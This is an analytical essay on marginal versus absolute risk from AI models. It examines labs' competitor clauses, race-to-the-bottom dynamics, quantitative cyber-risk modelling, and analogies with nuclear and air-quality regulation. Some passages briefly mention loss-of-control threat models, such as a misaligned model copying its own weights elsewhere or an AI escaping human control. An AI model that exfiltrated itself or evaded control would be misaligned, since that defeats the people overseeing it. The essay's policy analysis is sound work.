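This reply is correct if its assumptions hold, but they are strong. Suppose the thief picks one of the two laboratories at random and has a 10% chance of giving up if he finds the freezer locked. Locking one freezer then lowers the yearly risk by 5% × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 percentage points. If the pandemic would kill a million people, the lock prevents an expected 2,500 deaths a year, which would justify a very expensive lock.

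The director could also lock her freezer and try to persuade the other laboratory to do the same. If both did, the risk from the thief would fall from 5% to zero. Parfit argues that someone who has made the best choice given what others do may still have failed to do what she ought. She should also ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better together, and whether she could persuade the others. A calculation of marginal risk that treats the other laboratory's behaviour as fixed omits the possibility of persuading it.

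### Three questions about the same model

Much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from using one figure to answer several questions. In the example with five models, each question has a different figure as its answer.

| Question about Model 5 | Relevant quantity | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| What would its release change? | Marginal risk against the post-AI baseline | 0.08 percentage points |
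| In which disasters would it play a part? | Absolute risk | 0.20% |
| How dangerous is the world with all five models? | Total risk | 0.37% |

The developer needs the marginal figure to predict the consequences of the release. The absolute figure matters more for responsibility, although it doesn't determine how much blame the developer deserves, since the attackers share it and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution. Whether society should accept the activity as a whole depends on the total risk and on what people gain from AI. A total of 0.37% may be too high even if no developer could lower it alone.

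The critics are therefore right that a low marginal risk can't make an unacceptable activity acceptable. This is compatible with their opponents' correct point that a developer can't tell from the total what its own restraint would achieve.

Even with better figures, people would still disagree about whether taking part in a harm is wrong in itself. Budolfson gives the example of joining a group assault, which violates the victim's rights even if one more attacker makes no difference to the injuries. A laboratory director who thinks taking part is wrong in itself will lock her freezer even if she is certain that the thief will steal from the laboratory next door instead. A director who cares only about results will lock it if that lowers the risk enough to be worth the money, though either director should warn the other laboratory first.

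## May a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones?

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Under the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, other companies' models may affect whether a new model counts as dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included clauses that let them weaken their own safeguards in response to weak safeguards elsewhere.

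### How the clauses developed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained only an emergency exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help stop it. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception to ordinary competitors, and it kept the new wording in May 2025. The exception now applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The 2023 exception was meant to prevent a catastrophe, whereas this one was meant to spare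 Anthropic the burden of safeguards that would no longer prevent much harm. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

Version 3, from February 2026, made the exception part of the rule. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on several developers. An appendix ties some of the remaining commitments to competitors, so Anthropic's willingness to hold back depends partly on whether it has a significant lead.

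OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. The April 2025 version has a "Marginal risk" section, which applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

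The clause could have large effects, because at the Critical level OpenAI otherwise promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. No one outside the company has to agree. The clause may be dropped in the rewrite of the framework mentioned earlier.

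Google DeepMind moved the other way, at least in its wording. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025, but kept the clause on adjusting its security to that of comparable public models. It still argued that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them.

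### The case for following a rival

Safeguards cost money, delay releases and block some legitimate users. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a developer's strict safeguards achieve little, and the developer could spend the money on something that does prevent harm.

Strict safeguards can even increase total harm by driving users to a less safe rival. In an invented example, a careful developer has 100 million users and causes 0.1 serious accidents a year per million users, or 10 in total. Its rival causes one per million. The careful developer's filters irritate users so much that 20 million switch to the rival. The 80 million who stay then have 8 accidents a year and the 20 million who leave have 20, for a total of 28. If the developer had loosened its filters to keep all its users, and its rate had risen to 0.15 per million, the total would have been 15. Loosening the filters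 leads to fewer accidents only if more than about 5.6 million users would otherwise leave.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about development as a whole. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose much of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and colleagues think the fear of falling behind is especially important in what Holden Karnofsky in 2024 called a "high-stakes, global technology race".

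In a collective action problem, everyone would do better if all held back, but no one wants to hold back alone. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one developer.

| | Rivals stay strict | Rivals relax |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays strict | 4 | 0 |
| Developer relaxes | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rivals stay strict, staying strict is worth 4*p* on average and relaxing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Staying strict is better when *p* is above one half. A developer with these preferences would prefer to stay strict if it could verify that its rivals were too. Anthropic has described itself in roughly this way. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

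If the payoff for relaxing while the others stay strict were 5 instead of 3, relaxing would be better at every value of *p*. Verification alone would then be useless, and only a penalty or a binding rule could keep anyone strict. So the collective action argument supports regulation as well as a competitor clause, and its support for regulation is more important if the developer is sincere.

A clause that lets a developer match a rival's weaker safeguards could also discourage rivals from weakening theirs. If a company knows that others will match any cut in its safeguards, it can't expect a lasting advantage from the cut. This works only if the company can foresee the response and cares about the long term. A company that wants to release one model a month early may not mind if everyone else cuts their safeguards afterwards.

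### What the developer would have to know

To use such a clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties in establishing each of these, and note that the frameworks don't explain how developers would deal with them.

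Developers struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on a system card or a press release, which may report results from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. An overestimate makes the rival's model look too dangerous and so appears to justify relaxing safeguards. Companies can reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

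Safeguards are even harder to compare, because a rival may keep some secret, and others, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, leave few visible traces. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. A developer that overlooks some of its rival's safeguards will again be too quick to relax its own. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge anyone else's reliably.

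In the last step, the developer decides what counts as a "meaningful" increase (OpenAI's word) or a "small" one (Anthropic's), which safeguards it can loosen, and by how much. If the developer has an 80% chance of being right at each step, given that it was right at the earlier ones, it has only a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of being right at all three. Commercial pressure also biases the developer toward concluding that its rival is worse, because that conclusion saves it money.

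### When the risk of misuse stays the same

Even a developer with perfect information about its rival would increase the risk of misuse by relaxing its safeguards if attackers didn't know about the rival's model, couldn't easily switch to it, or gained something from using both. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it, and think attackers would probably gain something from using both.

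In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack with AI. A developer's model and its rival's are equally capable, and every attempt would succeed without safeguards. The rival's safeguards stop 40% of attempts and the developer's stop 95%. The developer wants to save money by switching to safeguards that stop 50%, which is still more than the rival's stop.

If all 100 attackers know both models and can use either, they choose the rival's. Then 60 attacks succeed whatever the developer does, so relaxing its safeguards adds no harm. But suppose 30 of the attackers use only the developer's model because they have never heard of the rival's.

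| Developer's safeguards stop | Successes among the 70 who choose freely | Successes among the other 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42 | 1.5 | 43.5 |
| 50% | 42 | 15 | 57 |

The change adds 13.5 successful attacks a year, an increase of 31%, even though the developer remains stricter than its rival. The 13.5 is the number of attackers who won't switch (30) multiplied by the fall in the share of attempts that the safeguards stop (0.45). A large, well-known company probably has many attackers who won't switch. A terrorist with little technical knowledge is more likely to have heard of ChatGPT than of the most dangerous open-weight model, and may not know how to run that model.

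Both figures would rise if some of the 70 used the two models together, because research has found that combining two models can enable harms that neither enables alone.

### Accidents and loss of control

The substitution argument hardly applies to accidents. A person who follows dangerous health advice from one chatbot was not seeking dangerous advice, and would not have switched to a rival's chatbot if the first had given better advice. Accidents therefore increase with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues think the more diffuse effects of AI on society may also grow with the number of risky models in use.

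For loss of control, they consider the total risk even less likely to stay the same. The earlier calculations showed that a second risky model adds little only if it shares the first one's flaws or if the total risk is already very high, and a developer that relied on either claim would be admitting something alarming.

OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these kinds of harm, but its condition about overall risk should lead to different results for each. If OpenAI assessed that risk honestly, it might sometimes be able to loosen a filter against weapons advice, but it would rarely be able to loosen protections against a model that acts on its own.

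### Open models and stolen weights

The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight. Anyone can download the model and test its capabilities, and anyone with some skill can remove its safeguards, so the first two steps become much easier. The situation is also permanent, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix weak safeguards later.

The EU's Code of Practice covers "safety mitigations" in Commitment 5 and "security mitigations", which include protection of the weights, in Commitment 6. It appears to allow comparison with open models only for security mitigations. Google DeepMind's remaining clause is also about security.

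Even for security, a comparison with rivals is incomplete, because tight security can also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy its own weights to another computer. An open model elsewhere does not reduce that risk.

### The race to the bottom

Competitor clauses can weaken safeguards across the industry even if every developer assesses its rivals perfectly. Williams and colleagues worry that these clauses let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. Others may then relax their own safeguards, either quickly to avoid a commercial disadvantage or gradually through many small steps.

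Suppose four developers have safeguards that stop 95% of attacks, and 100 well-informed attackers try each year, so five succeed. One developer then weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 40% of attacks. All the attackers use its model, and 60 succeed. The other three developers correctly conclude that their own strictness no longer makes a difference and relax their safeguards to 50%, and 60 attacks still succeed.

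A year later, the first developer returns to 95%. If the others had stayed strict, the number of successful attacks would fall back to five. Instead, the attackers move to one of the other three developers, and 50 attacks succeed. Each of those three developers' changes added no risk when it was made, but together they removed most of the benefit of the first developer's return to 95%. A developer that calculates its marginal risk on the day it relaxes its safeguards will miss this effect.

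The conditions in the clauses offer some protection. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival prevents it from having weaker safeguards than the rival, but allows it to drop almost to the rival's level, which could lead to many more accidents. If each of the four developers would cause 100 accidents a year without safeguards, and safeguards stop accidents at the same rates as attacks, there are 75 accidents a year after the first developer relaxes (60 + 3 × 5) and 210 after the other three relax too (60 + 3 × 50). The separate condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides what counts as meaningful.

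Public acknowledgement gives customers, journalists and regulators a chance to object. It also exposes the company to lawsuits. Williams and colleagues point out that a company can hardly call a harm unforeseeable after introducing and then weakening a safeguard against it. But the announcement can also alert attackers to the rival's model. In the example with 100 attackers, 30 didn't know about that model. If OpenAI's evidence that the rival was less safe reached all 30, and they could use the rival's model, the number of successful attacks would rise to 60. OpenAI would do better to give the details to a regulator in confidence.

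Anthropic's former promise to campaign for regulation is the only condition that could raise the standard for everyone, but it is hard to enforce. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, has accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited SB 53 in the company's defence. When a company wants changes to a bill, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is sabotaging the bill or improving it. The 2023 requirement to consult the authorities was clearer, but the 2024 clause doesn't include it.

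Neither Anthropic's 2024 clause nor OpenAI's requires the developer to restore its safeguards once the rival improves. A simple remedy would be to have any relaxation expire after six months unless the developer proves its case again. A rival's temporary lapse would then be less likely to lower the standard permanently.

### Is being safer than the competition enough?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a company's own plans can differ from its recommendations for the industry. But Anthropic presents its recommendations as what the whole industry would need to do to keep people safe. He argues that if Anthropic does less, its measures are presumably insufficient by its own standard. He thinks Anthropic should at least follow the rules it recommends while it is ahead of other companies.

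Anthropic could reply that measures that would be sufficient if every company adopted them may achieve little if only one does. That is a fair reply about attackers who can switch to another model, but not about accidents. It is also weaker for a company in the lead, because attackers have no equally capable rival model to switch to.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised version 3 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done anyway, such as filtering biological content very aggressively and delaying its model Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were costly. They are evidence that a company may be stricter than it has to be even without a binding commitment, although it can change its mind at any time. Calvin also objected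 to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If every developer believed this, none would slow down, since only one can be first.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The first signatories included Nobel laureates, open-source advocates and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

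The statement's verdict is closer to a judgement about absolute risk, since a company can be the safest in its industry and still not be safe. The statement doesn't estimate total risk or claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, which it describes as racing too. Anthropic had answered an earlier accusation with a relative claim, which could be true even if the accusation was too. When a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives", it replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

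Mint reports that Anthropic's share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage. This argument is about business rather than risk, but if a lead does compound in this way, a developer gains more by relaxing its safeguards while others stay strict. The situation then looks more like the version of the game in which verification alone doesn't work.

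The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, goes further and accuses Anthropic of "driving the race", in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic's rivals are partly reacting to it, so it can't treat their speed as fixed when it calculates what its own restraint would achieve. The same would be true of any leading developer.

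Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, is less certain about the ethics. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026), he says he is not sure whether someone may build a technology that threatens everyone's life because they could do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a developer that relaxed its safeguards because of a rival would have to show what it had done to make the rival improve.

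## When does a figure for absolute risk mislead?

A figure for a model's absolute risk, or for the total risk in a world that contains the model, can easily lead readers to blame the model for harm that would have happened without it. Nobody knows either figure precisely. A developer could still report one of them to avoid comparisons with careless rivals, since a rival's weak safeguards wouldn't make either figure look better.

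### Risk that existed before the model

In 2023, Soice and colleagues at MIT gave students without scientific training an hour to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens. Later that year, Gopal and colleagues asked hackathon participants to look for ways to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using two versions of an open-weight model. The original version usually refused to help, while a version tuned to answer everything gave some participants nearly all the key information.

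Neither study had a control group that used only the Internet. Gopal and colleagues could measure the effect of the refusals by comparing the two versions, but they could not measure how much the participants would have found with a search engine.

This was a common gap at the time. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against their six steps, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk. Those four covered spear-phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity (the hackathon study). The cybersecurity and biosecurity studies also didn't establish how much risk existed without open models.

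By early 2024, Mouton and colleagues at RAND and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had made the missing comparison with the Internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues report that both groups found language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. Those results apply only to the models of that time. In Anthropic's later planning trial, people using Claude Opus 4 did much better than the control group.

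In the invented trial with 100 novices, a developer without a control group could report only the 34 successes. A reader might then attribute all 34 to the model, although it added 29 or 4, depending on the baseline.

A study without a control group can still show that a model adds little risk, even though it can't show that a model adds a lot. If only 2 of the 100 novices had succeeded with the model, it could have added at most 2 successes, whatever the control group's result. Similarly, a model's absolute risk is normally an upper limit on the harm its release adds to the present world, because that harm normally happens through the model itself. If the limit is low enough, nobody needs to argue about substitutes. The main exception is a release that makes rivals hurry, because the resulting harm may happen through their models instead.

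### What withholding the model would achieve

In the example with five models, Model 5 plays a part in 20 disasters over 10,000 years, but withholding it would prevent only 8 of them. Anyone who took its absolute risk as the benefit of withholding it would overestimate that benefit by a factor of 2.5.

An error of this size could reverse a decision. Suppose each disaster costs $1 trillion, and society would lose $1.5 billion a year in benefits if the developer withheld the model. Withholding it would prevent $0.8 billion a year in expected damage, which is less than the lost benefits. But a developer who counted all $2 billion a year of expected damage done through the model would conclude that withholding it was worthwhile.

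A model's absolute risk can also fall without making anyone safer. If the developer raised Model 5's price and everyone who could do the same harm with an older model switched back to an older model, Model 5's absolute risk would fall from 0.20% to 0.08%, but the total risk would stay at 0.37%. A company could meet a target for absolute risk this way.

Absolute risk, the larger figure, is more useful when the developer considers measures other than withholding the model, because it indicates how much harm the developer has a chance to detect. The developer of a closed model can look for suspicious use and report it to the police. If this led to the arrest of half the perpetrators who use Model 5, it would prevent 10 of the 20 disasters, two more than withholding the model would. Six of those 10 perpetrators would have switched to another model if the developer had withheld Model 5.

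This chance depends on access. Kapoor and colleagues point out that, by default, developers of open models can't see how people use them. Even with a closed model, it is hard to distinguish an attacker searching for software vulnerabilities from a defender doing the same.

### How a quantitative risk model works

One of the first attempts to estimate real figures came in December 2025 from a team led by the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of these is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals copy and encrypt a firm's files and demand money. The method has six steps:

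1. Choose a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, so the team selected a few that were realistic and that AI was likely to affect.
2. Divide the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Their product is the expected yearly damage. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails.
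3. Estimate each factor without AI, from crime statistics, past cases and the advice of specialists.
4. Choose test results that indicate how much an AI system could help. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, each with 40 hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.
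6. Simulate the result many times. For each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty.

For ransomware against small firms, the baseline in step 3 is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay and their average payment is $550,000. These inputs are uncertain. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and estimates of the average ransom payment across firms of all sizes range from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that if all ransomware criminals earned as much as those in the scenario, they would collect about $600 million a year. The company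 Chainalysis estimated actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

The baseline may also reflect some use of AI, because many of the statistics come from the two or three years before the study, when criminals could already use chatbots. Murray and colleagues assume that chatbots made almost no difference, partly because the models of that time did badly on the two benchmarks.

The estimates with AI assume that attackers have unrestricted access to it and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. They therefore describe the total damage from one kind of attack in a world without effective safeguards, not the absolute risk of any particular model.

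### How precise the estimates are

The estimated damage with the AI systems of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage by states, perhaps because clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also give a technical reason for the lower estimates, which is that some baseline factors had a long tail of high values, while the estimates with AI often had a narrower range. Cutting off such a tail lowers the average.

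Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented specialists. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, and it predicted a much smaller increase than the humans did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Its estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

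Even the language model's estimates for the ransomware scenario were very uncertain. With the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of simulated results ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, so the top of the range was about 200 times the bottom. With an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $1 million difference between the baseline of $102 million and the most likely value with the AI of October 2025, $103 million, isn't a valid estimate of how much AI added. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average may be much higher.

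Even these ranges may leave out rare attacks with enormous costs, because the experts described their uncertainty about average damage. Readers also can't add up the nine scenarios to get the total risk from cyberattacks, because the team had to define each one narrowly in order to estimate it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

A dollar figure for the damage AI adds would be no more precise than one for the total damage. Suppose AI increases the damage from some kind of attack by 50%, and the damage without AI is between $10 million and $1 billion. The increase is then between $5 million and $500 million. Only the ratio is well known, and a regulator can't judge from the ratio alone whether the additional damage is tolerable.

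A wide range can also be precise enough for some decisions. If the range for ransomware is right, the damage is almost certainly above a $5 million limit and below a $2 billion one. Only a limit in between, such as $100 million, would require a better estimate.

Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and crime statistics show no change, someone should review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

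### Harms that need AI to exist

The third step of the method doesn't work in the usual way when the harm is a loss of control over an AI system. Murray and colleagues remark that such scenarios have no baseline. Such events don't happen without AI, so there are no historical frequencies to adjust, and multiplying a baseline of zero attempts by any factor still gives zero.

New kinds of cyberattack cause a similar problem. For example, Murray and colleagues assume that no amateur hackers attack the control systems of uranium-processing plants today. An expert therefore can't estimate how much AI would increase the number of attempts, and has to choose a number with no record to start from.

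The risk of an AI system escaping did not exist before AI, so a pre-AI baseline makes it no easier to estimate. A developer could use a post-AI baseline if other developers already have systems that could escape, but someone would first have to estimate the risk from those systems.

### Who has to keep the total below a limit?

The total yearly risk of 0.37% in the five-model example isn't attributable to any one developer. A critic could blame all of it on Model 5, although 0.10 percentage points would exist without modern AI. Each developer could also excuse itself by pointing to the other four. The cyber study doesn't settle such disputes, because it divides the increase in damage among the four factors, such as the number of attackers, rather than among companies.

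People other than AI developers may be best placed to reduce a risk. Kapoor and colleagues argue that limiting sexual images of real people made without consent would require developers of open models to work with social media companies and with sites that host customised models. They also find it unclear how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety. If one company customises another's open model and makes it more dangerous, both companies might count the resulting risk as their own, or neither might.

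Some researchers propose tolerance thresholds, which limit expected harm rather than a model's capabilities. Murray and colleagues think people could agree on such limits more easily because expected harm is more concrete. To apply one, a regulator has to work out what share of the limit each scenario may use, and then how much harm the safeguards must prevent.

Suppose a regulator will accept $1 billion a year in additional ransomware damage from AI, and allots $100 million of that to attacks on small firms. If AI without safeguards would add $250 million a year in damage from these attacks, the safeguards have to prevent at least 60% of it. If tests indicate that they prevent 70%, the remaining $75 million is within the limit.

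The regulator also has to make clear that the limit covers only the damage AI adds. The baseline for ransomware against small firms was already $102 million, so the industry couldn't meet a $100 million limit on total damage even if every AI company closed.

A tolerance threshold could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. In a hypothetical example, company A has three models, each with a 0.15% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Company B has one model with a 0.30% chance, and company C has one with a 0.10% chance. If the disasters are independent accidents, the industry's total risk is about 0.85%.

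| Limit | Who exceeds it | How to comply without reducing the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20% per model | B | Offer the product as two models, each for half of the users |
| 0.40% per company | A | Move one model to a separate company |
| 0.80% for the industry | All three together | Impossible, but each company can wait for the others to act |

Under the limit per model, company A doesn't have to reduce its risk, although it causes more than half of the total. Under the limit per company, A does have to reduce its risk, but nothing limits the total. If A and B reduced their risks to comply with the first two limits, the total would be 0.70%. Four new companies with a risk of 0.10% each would then raise it to 1.10%, and every company would still comply.

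A shared risk budget limits the industry's total risk, but a regulator needs a particular company to hold responsible. It seems most workable to set the industry's budget first and then divide it into company allowances, with a reserve for newcomers. A company would have no reason to split a product into several models, because its allowance would cover all of them. The regulator would still have to monitor the total, because a company could meet its allowance by driving attackers to a competitor. It would also need an estimate of the total to decide how large the allowances should be, even though that estimate doesn't show which company is to blame.

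### When readers need the absolute figure

If a harm is new, comparing it with the past adds nothing to the absolute figure. However, an assessor may not think of the harm at all. Murray and colleagues admit that they favoured attacks that were common in the past over possibilities such as AI worms that attack self-driving cars, but they consider this reasonable for forecasts of about a year.

If a model has no close substitutes, its absolute risk is also a good estimate of the harm that withholding it would prevent. If no older model could have replaced Model 5, withholding it would have prevented all 20 disasters instead of 8. A developer with a clear lead should therefore report the absolute figure, and can't dismiss it by arguing that attackers would use another model. Once competitors have comparable models, the absolute figure will exceed the relative one.

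The absolute figure is also more important when a decision is irreversible. Suppose Model 5's developer released its weights openly because the model would add only 0.08 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the developers of the four older models later withdrew them, attackers would have only Model 5, and the risk it adds would rise from 0.08 points to 0.27, the entire increase since before modern AI. Its absolute risk would rise much less, from 0.20% to 0.27%. The developer couldn't then withdraw Model 5, because people would already have copies.

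For irreversible harm, such as human extinction, the total risk matters most. Society can learn from its mistakes after an ordinary disaster and reduce the yearly risk, but not after extinction. At 0.37% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is about 31%. Without Model 5, at 0.29% a year, it would be about 25%. The six-point difference is relevant to the decision about Model 5, but people who want to know whether humanity is likely to survive the century need the 31%.

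The same increase can do much more damage when the total is close to a limit. The limit may be a practical one rather than one set by a regulator. Kapoor and colleagues mention the concern that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police. Suppose investigators can handle 10,000 cases a year and a new model adds 800. If they already had 5,000 cases, they could investigate all the new ones, but if they had 9,700, they would have to leave 500 uninvestigated.

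## How do other regulated fields combine increments and totals?

Regulators in other fields have long had to judge changes that each add little risk or pollution. American rules for nuclear reactors and air quality limit both the increase and the total. European railway engineers use one principle for the increase and another for the total. American law lets manufacturers sell many medical devices after comparing them with an earlier product, with no limit on the total risk. Metal hip implants are an example of how this can go wrong.

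### Changes to a nuclear reactor

Many changes to a reactor's design or operation need approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and some of them make an accident slightly more likely. In July 1998 the NRC published a guide to judging such requests, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions*, usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174. Operators may use other methods if they can justify them. The figures below come from the guide's third revision, NRC (2018).

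The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that badly damage the fuel. Operators estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how equipment failures, human errors and hazards such as earthquakes could combine to cause accidents, and calculates how often each accident would happen.

| Region | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | The NRC's response |
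|---|---|---|
| I | More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally does not consider the change |
| II | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| III | Less than 1 in 1 million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total |

In an invented example, an operator wants permission to keep an emergency generator out of service for 14 days instead of 3 during repairs. This would raise the core damage frequency by 3 in a million. The change falls in Region II, so the NRC looks at the plant's total frequency. The NRC will consider the request if that total is 4 in 100,000, but not if it is 2 in 10,000.

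The change increases the existing risk by 7.5% at the safer plant and only 1.5% at the more dangerous one, but the NRC is stricter there. By contrast, an AI developer that uses a competitor clause treats a high existing risk as a reason to tolerate the risk it adds.

The operator must also meet a second set of limits, each ten times lower, for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can shelter or leave.

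An operator could try to avoid the condition on the total by dividing the change into four requests, each adding 0.75 in a million, so that all four fall in Region III. To catch this, the NRC says that the operator's risk model should include the effects of earlier changes, and that the operator should report the calculated effect of each submitted change not yet in the model. Even in Region III, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce the risk if a partial analysis, a known weakness or the plant's history suggests that the total is well above 1 in 10,000.

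The baseline moves because the operator compares each change with the plant as it is now. The condition on total risk limits how much risk can accumulate, but it applies to one reactor at a time, and the guide doesn't limit the number of reactors. A country with 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, would have about a 1% chance of core damage somewhere each year.

The NRC does not decide by the estimates alone, because they leave out some influences that nobody knows how to model, such as how well the company is run. The operator must also preserve several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and monitor the equipment after the change. The NRC calls the boundaries between regions approximate, and its staff can use their judgement near them. Where operators may approve their own changes, however, they must ask the NRC if a result is above the limits.

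### One more factory in a clean area

American air quality law started with limits on the total. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national standards, which are maximum concentrations of certain pollutants in outdoor air. *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2005) explains that until the early 1970s the EPA ignored the possibility that air in clean areas might worsen until it reached those limits. Environmentalists sued and won. Congress wrote the resulting programme, Prevention of Significant Deterioration, into law in 1977.

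The programme adds a second limit, called an increment, which EPA (2007) defines as the maximum increase allowed above an area's baseline concentration. The baseline plus the increment gives a local ceiling, which can't be higher than the national standard. The figures below are annual averages for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), in micrograms per cubic metre of air. The national standard was 50 when Stensvaag wrote. The baselines are hypothetical.

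| Area | Baseline | Increment | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large national park | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Ordinary clean area | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Ordinary area closer to the standard | 40 | 17, of which only 10 is usable | 50 |

The EPA abolished this annual standard in 2006, but the increments of 4 and 17 were still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020).

Under the rule reproduced in *Circuit Court Decision on PM2.5 SILs and SMCs*, a company that wants to build a large new plant must show that its emissions, together with all other relevant increases and reductions, would not contribute to a breach of the national standard or the increment. Everyone in the area therefore shares the same increment.

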